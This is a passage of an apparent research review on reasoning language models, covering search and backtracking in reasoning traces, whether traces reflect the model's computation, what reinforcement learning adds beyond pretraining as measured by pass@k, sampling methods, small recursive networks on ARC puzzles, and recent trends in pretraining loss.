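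Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model's representation of the board becomes unreliable after a few moves. MuZero had a similar problem on Atari games, where more search soon stopped helping. The traces in this study generate and compare alternatives, so they contain a shallow kind of search. However, they don't seem to use evaluations of later positions to revise those of earlier ones, which is what makes deep search effective in chess.

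### Keeping track of the branches

When a model returns to an earlier idea, its reasoning trace often includes a phrase like "let me try a different approach" but doesn't identify the point it is returning to. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested whether this omission matters, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

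In one system, the model wrote the whole search as a trace and could use everything in it to choose the next step. In the other, ordinary software kept the frontier and always expanded the option with the best score. The same language model supplied the scores using only the current state, the proposed action and the goal. Both systems learned first from example searches and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short searches.

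The researchers also trained the trace-writing model on a second format, which numbers every state and labels each step with the state it starts from. These labels, called parent pointers, turn the trace into an explicit tree. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

| System | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| External search | 99.8% (8.6) | 100% (17.0) | 99.1% (64.1) |
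| Ordinary trace | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| Trace with parent pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |

The ordinary trace did not beat external search, even though the model had access to the whole history. With parent pointers, the model solved every block and grid puzzle in fewer steps than external search needed. On Sokoban it still solved fewer puzzles than external search, partly because the model has to write the result of each move and can get it wrong, while the external software always computes it correctly. When the researchers prevented the model from making illegal moves, it solved 98.9% of the Sokoban puzzles in 54.7 steps.

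In most failures of the ordinary trace, the search had succeeded. In 94% of the failed grid puzzles and 71% of the failed Sokoban puzzles, the trace had visited every state on a route to the goal, but the model then wrote down a wrong plan. Counting these, the searches found a solution to about 99.7% of the grid puzzles and 96% of the Sokoban puzzles.

In a depth-first search, a model has to check whether it has tried every branch at the current point before it goes back. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) finds that transformers fail at this when the record of visited branches is scattered through the trace. The paper's remedy is to list the visited branches again where the model has to decide whether to go back.

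The lack of an explicit frontier is therefore a handicap, but at least in these puzzles a model can learn to write the missing information down. Kang and colleagues tested only one small model, on puzzles with exact states. It is much less clear what the numbered states would be in an open-ended argument.

### Going back or starting again

A model that can backtrack might still do worse than one that makes several fresh attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at equal numbers of operations. One set of models learned from complete depth-first searches, including the dead ends. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts at test time. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which assumes a perfect verifier.

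Fresh attempts did better than backtracking on Countdown with four numbers, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles with about 20 of the 81 squares filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution takes three operations, so starting again loses little work. In Sudoku, a fresh attempt throws away dozens of squares that may be correct.

The model trained on the Countdown traces also learned a poor method. The depth-first program that generated the traces solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model failed on much the same ones. It did not improve when its size was increased from 3 million to 144 million parameters, while the models trained only on solutions got better with size. When the researchers left one intermediate step out of the written search, so that the model had to compute it internally, backtracking roughly matched fresh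 attempts. Training on traces that included every step had apparently made the model less likely to do internally the work it could do without writing it out.

Reinforcement learning raised the backtracking model's accuracy on Countdown to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from, and the model began to search differently. The other model came to solve just over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt, but it had already been able to solve all of these within 64 attempts. Its attempts also became so similar that making more of them helped much less. Reinforcement learning thus helped the model that could already explore within one trace more than it helped the other, which may help explain why reinforcement learning and long traces work well together.

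Longer traces can also help for a reason unrelated to exploration. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 28.5 million parameters to find the route with the lowest total edge weight through a layered graph. Some models learned from an efficient method that works through the graph layer by layer in about 33 steps. Others learned from a depth-first method that takes about 58 steps and has to revise its results whenever it finds a lower-weight route to a point.

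With the same number of training tokens, the models that learned the inefficient method saw fewer graphs but did better on new ones. The extra length of their traces did not explain this. Traces that explored the graph in random order took about 43 steps and produced the worst models. Repeating the steps of the efficient method did not help either. The models were most confident about the next token in the depth-first traces, so Alberghi and colleagues suggest that small, regular steps are easier to learn.

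Every trace in that experiment led to the best route, so the longer traces did not produce better results. When a trained model writes a long trace that repeatedly returns to earlier steps and revises them, the trace's length may partly reflect which procedures are easy to learn from text, and it does not reliably measure how much the model has explored.

### Whether the written steps matter

Using extracted trees as evidence assumes that the words in a trace are related to the computation. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts this. Its main experiment uses A*, a search method that keeps an explicit frontier and always explores the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. Searchformer, the model in *Beyond A\** (2024), had already learned from written records of A* searches, each followed by the solution.

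In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on traces of A* search through 30-by-30 mazes. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on solutions found a correct path 10% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with A* traces.

The researchers then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze. These traces had the right format but contained no useful information about the maze they were paired with. The model trained on them scored 83.3%, slightly better than the model trained on correct traces. After reinforcement learning, the shuffled-trace model reached 99.5% and the correct-trace model 89.6%. On mazes with loops, the shuffled-trace model scored 89.1% and the correct-trace model 56.2%.

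Even models that had learned from correct traces did not always reach correct answers by correct steps. On familiar mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct answers followed a fully valid trace. On mazes that needed longer searches than those in training, the figure for a separately trained model was 52%. On mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The test is strict, because one false step makes a whole trace invalid, but rewarding correct answers did not keep the traces accurate.

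Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. The models wrote more on familiar mazes when A* would have needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on mazes of another kind. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained on complex mazes but failed on an empty grid, often writing until it ran out of space.

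Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens in a reasoning trace help models, but deny that readers can rely on their apparent meaning. They argue that an "aha" in a trace does not show a sudden realisation. They suggest instead that the model learns to add whatever text makes a correct answer more probable, whether or not the text makes sense to people. If so, a trace that looks exactly like a search might not be one.

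The words of the shuffled traces can't hold intermediate results about the maze, but the traces give the model thousands of extra forward passes. The model could use these to work on the maze in its hidden states, much as Pfau and colleagues' models used rows of dots. That would explain why a meaningless trace helps, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not test it. If the explanation is correct, the finding should not extend to problems that need additional serial steps, because such tokens, like the dots, add only parallel computation.

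There is also direct evidence that the content of traces matters in larger models. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at many points and had the model finish each partial trace 128 times. The share of correct completions estimates how promising the trace was at that point, which is the value function a tree search would need. On AIME problems, this share often jumped when the trace reached a key insight and dropped when the trace followed a false lead. Among correct traces by Qwen3-32B, 36% contained a sharp rise and 18% a sharp drop.

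The researchers also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace. As little as the first 20% enabled them to solve problems they previously could not. This worked even across model families, such as from GPT-OSS-20B to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Text that only suited one model's internal workings would be unlikely to help a different model, so this is strong evidence that some of the mathematics in these traces helps solve the problem.

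Bachmann and colleagues found that some jumps in the chance of success came at steps that look trivial to a person. They also found that lucky guesses, in which the chance of success stayed near zero until the answer appeared, made up about 20% of the correct traces of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and none of Qwen3-32B's. Such guesses inflate pass@k.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model can depend on an insight it has written down and also write pages that have no effect on its answer, as the four-in-a-row players seem to have done. Trees extracted from traces therefore show which alternatives a model wrote about, but finding out which ones it used requires experiments that change the text.

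### When more backtracking would pay off

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out mathematically what a model has to do for repeated attempts within one trace to beat independent ones. If a problem has 20 steps and each step has two options, one of them right, a model that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

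Now suppose that after each failure the model can identify the first wrong step and avoids it from then on. Each failure settles at least one of the 20 choices, so the model succeeds within 21 attempts. This is faster than ruling out a million possible attempts one at a time, because ruling out an early step removes everything that could have followed from it.

The theorem allows for a much less reliable model. The model needs only some minimum chance of finding the earliest mistake after making it several times, and each time it finds the mistake, that step only has to become less likely. The base model must also have some chance of choosing a correct next step, and the search must not resume from a step it has already rejected. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with the number of steps and the number of options, while independent sampling needs exponentially many in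 the worst case.

If the model detects mistakes only in the second half of its attempts, the advantage disappears. In the 20-step example, its chance of getting the first step right would not improve during the first thousand or so failures. Encouraging steps that look promising can even reduce the chance of success, because the model may encourage a wrong one. Wolf and colleagues checked some of the theory's qualitative predictions on reasoning models, but did not measure an exponential gain.

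This theory makes the dispute over the word "search" less important. A trace that returns to alternatives can gain enormously from more computation if the model finds its early mistakes, but may have no advantage over separate attempts if it doesn't. Using an explicit search tree doesn't guarantee that more computation will help either. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that a language model using AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on GSM8K and the Game of 24 as the search budget grew.

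The experiments provide little direct evidence about very large budgets. Before reinforcement learning, Qin and colleagues' backtracking models gained less and less from each doubling of compute, while the gains from independent attempts stayed steady. But these traces had at most 4,096 tokens, and most of the models in the puzzle experiments had well under a billion parameters and trained on a single kind of problem. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero in Go with a 100-fold increase beyond its training budget, but none of these studies tested an increase that large.

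Larger models may also search differently. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 92 mazes, using an average of about 1,100 tokens per solved maze. Gemini 3 Flash solved 53 and used 14 times as many tokens. At least in these tests, the better model wrote out less of its search.

Outsiders can't examine the strongest models' searches in the same way, because the developers of those models publish only summaries of the traces. *TsuGO* (2026) reconstructs search trees from models' attempts at Go problems. It includes trees built from such summaries, but can't compare their sizes with those of trees built from full traces. A developer with full access could give one model the same budget for a single trace, for independent attempts and for an external tree search, and then raise that budget far beyond the one used in training. This comparison would show much more about scaling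 than the structure of the traces can.

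## How far reasoning models depend on pretraining

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games. Almost all large reasoning models instead start from a pretrained language model. The pretrained model can provide the system's starting weights, proposals for steps or answers to try, and the language in which the system writes its reasoning.

R1-Zero took its initial parameters and first attempts from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, and it reasoned in the Chinese and English of that model's training text. Other systems rely on pretraining for fewer of these three things. Tree of Thoughts took its proposals from GPT-4 without training it further. Coconut keeps a pretrained model's weights but replaces written steps with hidden ones, so a model that reasons without words may still owe most of its ability to pretraining. The small transformers that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained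 to search graphs wrote long traces without having seen ordinary text.

### Finding a first success

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, so it needs at least an occasional success to start from.

Suppose a network with random parameters picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only one answer of 20 tokens is correct. Its chance of writing that answer is 1 in 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. Even if 10³⁰ different wordings counted as correct, the chance would be only about 10⁻⁶⁴ per attempt, and R1-Zero made about five million attempts during training. A pretrained model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer to reinforce in a group of 64 attempts.

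Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training a language model differs from training a program to play Go or Atari games because there are so many possible texts that a model starting from scratch would almost never find a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible text probable. But it also restricts exploration, since most attempts that depart from the pretrained model's habits are nonsense and earn no reward. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the successes already within those habits.

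AlphaZero didn't face this problem because when a program plays against itself, one side can win even if both move at random. The earliest games therefore already provide feedback.

The argument also depends on the reward being all or nothing. If a checker confirmed each token separately, the random network would need at most a million guesses (20 × 50,000) to find the 20-token answer. Easier practice problems and partial credit could therefore partly replace pretraining, but few tasks in ordinary language have a checker that can grade every small step.

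### Base models with many attempts

A base model is a model before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't, or only makes it solve the same problems more reliably. They tested models from several families before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

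The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how the performance of a model with 7 billion parameters changed during training, measured on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training so far | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
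| 300 updates | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 updates | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt but lower it with many. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero, perhaps because groups of eight attempts rarely contained a success on B. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

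On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar result on GSM8K. A small base model's most probable answer was wrong on 29 problems that the model got right after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

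Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Results were similar on coding problems, where a correct answer is much harder to guess because the program has to pass a set of tests.

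Pass@256 declined less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. After 150 updates, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 97.2% of 500 MATH problems within 256 attempts, compared with 96.2% for the base model, and fell below the base model only later in training. Three of the six training algorithms tested also left the model slightly above its base on the competition problems. The experiments are stronger evidence that this kind of training makes few new problems solvable than that it always makes some problems unsolvable.

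Copying another model's reasoning traces did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. This fits the exploration argument, because the traces contained steps that the smaller model would rarely have found on its own.

### Longer training

Most of the models in these experiments had trained for a few hundred updates, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. The best-known evidence that it does comes from ProRL, a project by Liu and colleagues. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL showed that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a language model can solve. BroRL has the same aim but increases the number of attempts per question. When Yue and colleagues raised this number from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved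 slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version of ProRL and 19 other trained models, each against the model it had started from. He divided every gain in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the trained model more often answers before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** it is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that its base finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracted the reverse cases, in which only the base succeeded.

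Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Just 3.5% of these held up when he sampled more answers or had the solutions read.

When the base model often ran out of tokens, training helped mostly by getting it to finish its answers within the limit. On problems where training had helped under a 4,000-token limit, raising the limit to 64,000 increased the base models' accuracy from 44% to 80%, higher than the trained models had scored with 4,000. When the base model already had enough tokens, training mainly made it more reliable. The later ProRL model's gain in physics came entirely from finishing more answers, though it was slightly more reliable than its base model on problems that both could finish.

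These results weaken ProRL's claim but don't refute it. All 20 models were trained from models that had already learned to write long traces, often by copying a stronger model, so there was less left to discover. For most of the 20, physics made up about 1% of the training data or less, although ProRL's later version was trained on science problems.

Other experiments have found that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model was practically unable to produce complete solutions to the hardest problems even in 1,024 attempts, while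 the model trained by reinforcement learning solved them reliably within 16. A model trained to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off. This second study used a controlled setting with 80 test problems, so it shows that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not how often it does.

The results for agents, which can use tools over several rounds, are also mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that could search for information. On one group of questions, with 64 attempts at each, models trained by reinforcement learning solved five that they couldn't solve before and failed one that they could, while models trained by copying gained three and lost seven. These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with two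 attempts than its base model did with 16. That is a large gain in reliability, but 16 attempts are too few to show what the base model could do with hundreds.

The size of the base model also matters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, which learned from fewer samples and reached higher scores than a model with 104 billion. The paper describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of solvable problems grows, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which the model becomes more reliable within that range. If this pattern is general, researchers could draw different conclusions about the same method from short and long training runs.

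### What pass@k can show about new abilities

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. If all of 256 attempts fail, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 1.2%, and if all of 1,024 fail, below about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce any solution. Calling a problem "solvable" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

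Pass@k can fall because a model's attempts have become more alike, even if the model has lost no knowledge. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by sampling the trained model's tokens more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts, so the loss of variety explains only part of the difference.

A deeper difficulty is that a new ability can consist of familiar steps. Suppose a proof requires 20 steps, and the base model takes each one correctly with probability 10%. It will produce the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already take every step, but no feasible amount of sampling would have produced the proof. Yang found something similar for individual steps. In a random sample, nine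 of the ten new steps that a person confirmed also appeared somewhere in the base model's attempts.

Whether training created the ability to write this proof or only brought it out is then partly a matter of definition. In practice, a user with a perfect checker and a large compute budget could sometimes get the same answers from the base model, but only the reliable model is useful without a checker.

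Developers use pass@k to judge a base model before training it further. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that its developers test base models on hard problems with many independent attempts, because these models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples. By the exploration argument, such a score also indicates how many of those problems would provide a reward during training.

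### Better sampling instead of training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more probable, a better sampling method might do the same without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by sampling complete texts in proportion to the base model's probability for each, raised to a power α. This favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability.

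The method differs from making each token choice less random because it favors beginnings that lead to one likely ending. Suppose a trace can begin with word A, which has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely endings, or with word B, which has a probability of 40% and leads to only one. With α = 4, sharpening the choice of the first word alone gives A a probability of 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84%. But each complete text that starts with A has a probability of only 6%, compared with 40% for the text that starts with B, so sharpening the complete texts gives B a probability of 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.06⁴), or 99.5%.

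Computing these probabilities exactly would require comparing every possible text. The algorithm instead repeatedly rewrites parts of a trace and keeps or rejects each new version by comparing probabilities. It needs no verifier, but it generates far more text than it keeps. Karan and Du report that its accuracy with one final answer matched, and sometimes beat, that of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

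Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the benefit of power sampling depends on the problems. On 500 MATH problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because power sampling favours high-probability text and repetitive text is easy to predict.

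The base model's probabilities contain useful information about which reasoning is good. But on harder problems, the most probable text is often wrong, and a reward based on the answer provides information that the base model lacks.

### The decisions that training changes

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems to find where their behavior differs. The base model generated each solution, but where the two models' choices of next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

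| What writes the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

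Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the trained model's gain. A single word can't teach mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from prompting the base model to write in a way it had already learned. But most of the improvement depended on the trained model's choices later in the response. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" made its results worse, because a fixed rule also interrupts reasoning that is going well.

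Changing 4% of a long trace takes many edits, though the paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions". In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, the researchers counted 9,099 changes, or about 240 per answer. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Each change became part of the text that the base model continued from, and the average response grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. The researchers had to run the trained model at every step to know which token to insert, so the experiment shows where the effect of training appears but doesn't provide a substitute for training that takes less compute.

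The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically clear. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can teach useful choices even if the trained model, writing by itself, explores fewer solutions. Ordinary pass@k comparisons don't separate these two effects. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't show that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never have produced.

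### Small networks without language

Some networks learn to solve hard puzzles without language pretraining. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) has 27 million parameters and learned from 1,000 examples per task. It repeatedly updates its hidden state, with different parts of the network working at different speeds, a design modelled on the brain. It solved difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes and did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

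The hierarchy in the model's name may have contributed little. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that the gains came largely from running the network repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, supports this, since it drops the hierarchy and uses one network with only 7 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The network starts with the question, a first guess at the answer and a hidden state.
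2. It updates the hidden state several times, using the question and the current answer.
3. It uses the new hidden state to revise the answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

With six hidden updates and one answer update per round, for example, 16 rounds would run the network 112 times in sequence. Like looped language models, the model gets a lot of serial computation from very few parameters, but it can also revise a complete answer each round.

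Its scores were competitive with those that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists for much larger language models from the spring of 2025. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the benchmark, and scores below 5% on it mean little.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
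| Claude 3.7, with 8,000 thinking tokens | 21.2% | 0.9% |

CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that it scores 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. Evidently, a network can perform well on these puzzles without pretraining on internet text.

But systems built on language models soon moved ahead. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that used Grok 4 to write and improve instructions for solving each puzzle, and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the benchmark.

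The small networks also avoid the exploration problem, because they learn from examples with correct answers and never have to find a first success by chance. Their inputs and outputs are grids with a fixed format, and they can't read a question in words, look up a fact or apply what they learned from mazes to a proof. They are good evidence that a network can learn long serial computations without language, but not that a network could learn to answer open-ended questions that way.

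### Recent progress in pretraining

Reinforcement learning and longer traces attracted more attention than pretraining in 2025 and 2026, but figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026 suggest that pretraining improved quickly that year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset.

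Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁰·⁹¹, or about 40%. The table's figures come from Pachocki's article, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

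| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The effect of these small differences multiplies over a long text. A passage of 20 typical tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ at GPT-4's loss, compared with 10⁻⁹⁴ for tokens chosen at random. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 20-token passage 20 times more probable and a 100-token passage about three million times more probable. If correct solutions behaved like typical text, a better base model would find its first correct solution far sooner. Correct solutions may not behave this way, because the measurements cover OpenAI's own computer code and average over easy and hard tokens.

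Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

The rapid fall may have happened because OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall need not continue. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons with the older models. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement,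 though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The same data show how much a model can improve without a better base. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) makes a closer comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, but the two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

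Pretraining loss does not, by design, measure gains from reinforcement learning or reasoning traces, so a model can become much better at solving problems with no change in its loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI notes that writing a reasoning trace does not reduce a model's perplexity.

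In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, while broad capability indexes stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposed explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, the value of a better base model may depend on how long it can usefully reason, and loss and test-time compute would have to be measured together.

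Pretraining has also depended heavily on better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers could draw on the whole web and train a separate model to select the most useful pages.

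The result may not carry over to the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and lose more when strict filtering means training on the same text repeatedly. Patel and Han add that better model designs also made it possible to use much more computation, a benefit their measure of efficiency leaves out. They did not test synthetic data, which is training text written by models. How much further pretraining can improve will depend partly on how well synthetic data can add to the limited supply of human writing.

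## Whether reasoning models fit the bitter lesson

Pretrained models get most of their knowledge from human writing, and reinforcement learning and long reasoning traces use computation to get more out of that knowledge. People who emphasise the computation see reasoning models as the latest success of Sutton's bitter lesson. But because reasoning models start from human writing, Sutton expects other methods to overtake them.

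### Traces as learned search

In his essay, Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Pretraining applied learning on an enormous scale, and o1 can be read as adding search. OpenAI rewarded o1 for correct answers rather than programming a search procedure into it, and the model came to break problems into steps, correct mistakes and abandon failing approaches. Noam Brown has said that these behaviours emerged from training while the team was still planning how to enable them.

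This resembles the cases Sutton describes, in which a trained system learns for itself what researchers had meant to build in. The match is imperfect because o1's pretraining text already contained examples of people checking and correcting their work.

Test-time compute also has a lot of room to grow. Brown has pointed out that a typical query costs about a cent, while some problems are worth millions of dollars to solve, so spending per query could increase tenfold at least eight times. OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, which is four or five tenfold increases over a typical query.

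Pandey writes in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* that in February 2025, OpenAI's reasoning team was using more compute for reinforcement learning and "saturating all their environments every few weeks". An environment here is a set of tasks with automatic scoring. This is good evidence that the method turns computation into ability. It also means that people had to supply harder tasks every few weeks, which more computation alone does not do.

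### McLaughlin's forecast

Aidan McLaughlin predicted a shift towards longer thinking in *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson*, which he wrote in 2024 before OpenAI announced o1. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that, like AlphaZero, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. In 2019 Leela overtook Stockfish, which still judged positions with hand-written formulas. The Leela team then trained its largest network so far, but Leela lost to Stockfish in 2020.

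Breunig (2025) explains in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that Stockfish's developers had replaced the hand-written formulas with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. They combined it with a search that used the hardware better and looked further ahead.

McLaughlin concluded from Stockfish's win that better search could beat a bigger network. Breunig treats the win as a limit on the bitter lesson, because the Stockfish team made its model smaller and kept a search program designed for chess. But Stockfish won after replacing human judgement with learned judgement and applying it to a huge number of positions, and Sutton recommends both learning and search. The win is evidence against the claim that the largest network always wins, which is narrower than the bitter lesson.

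McLaughlin expected language models to benefit from search in the same way. In a companion note, *Search vs Training*, he concedes that training a larger model is generally a more efficient use of compute. The advantage of search is that a user can apply it to a narrow problem today instead of waiting for the next model.

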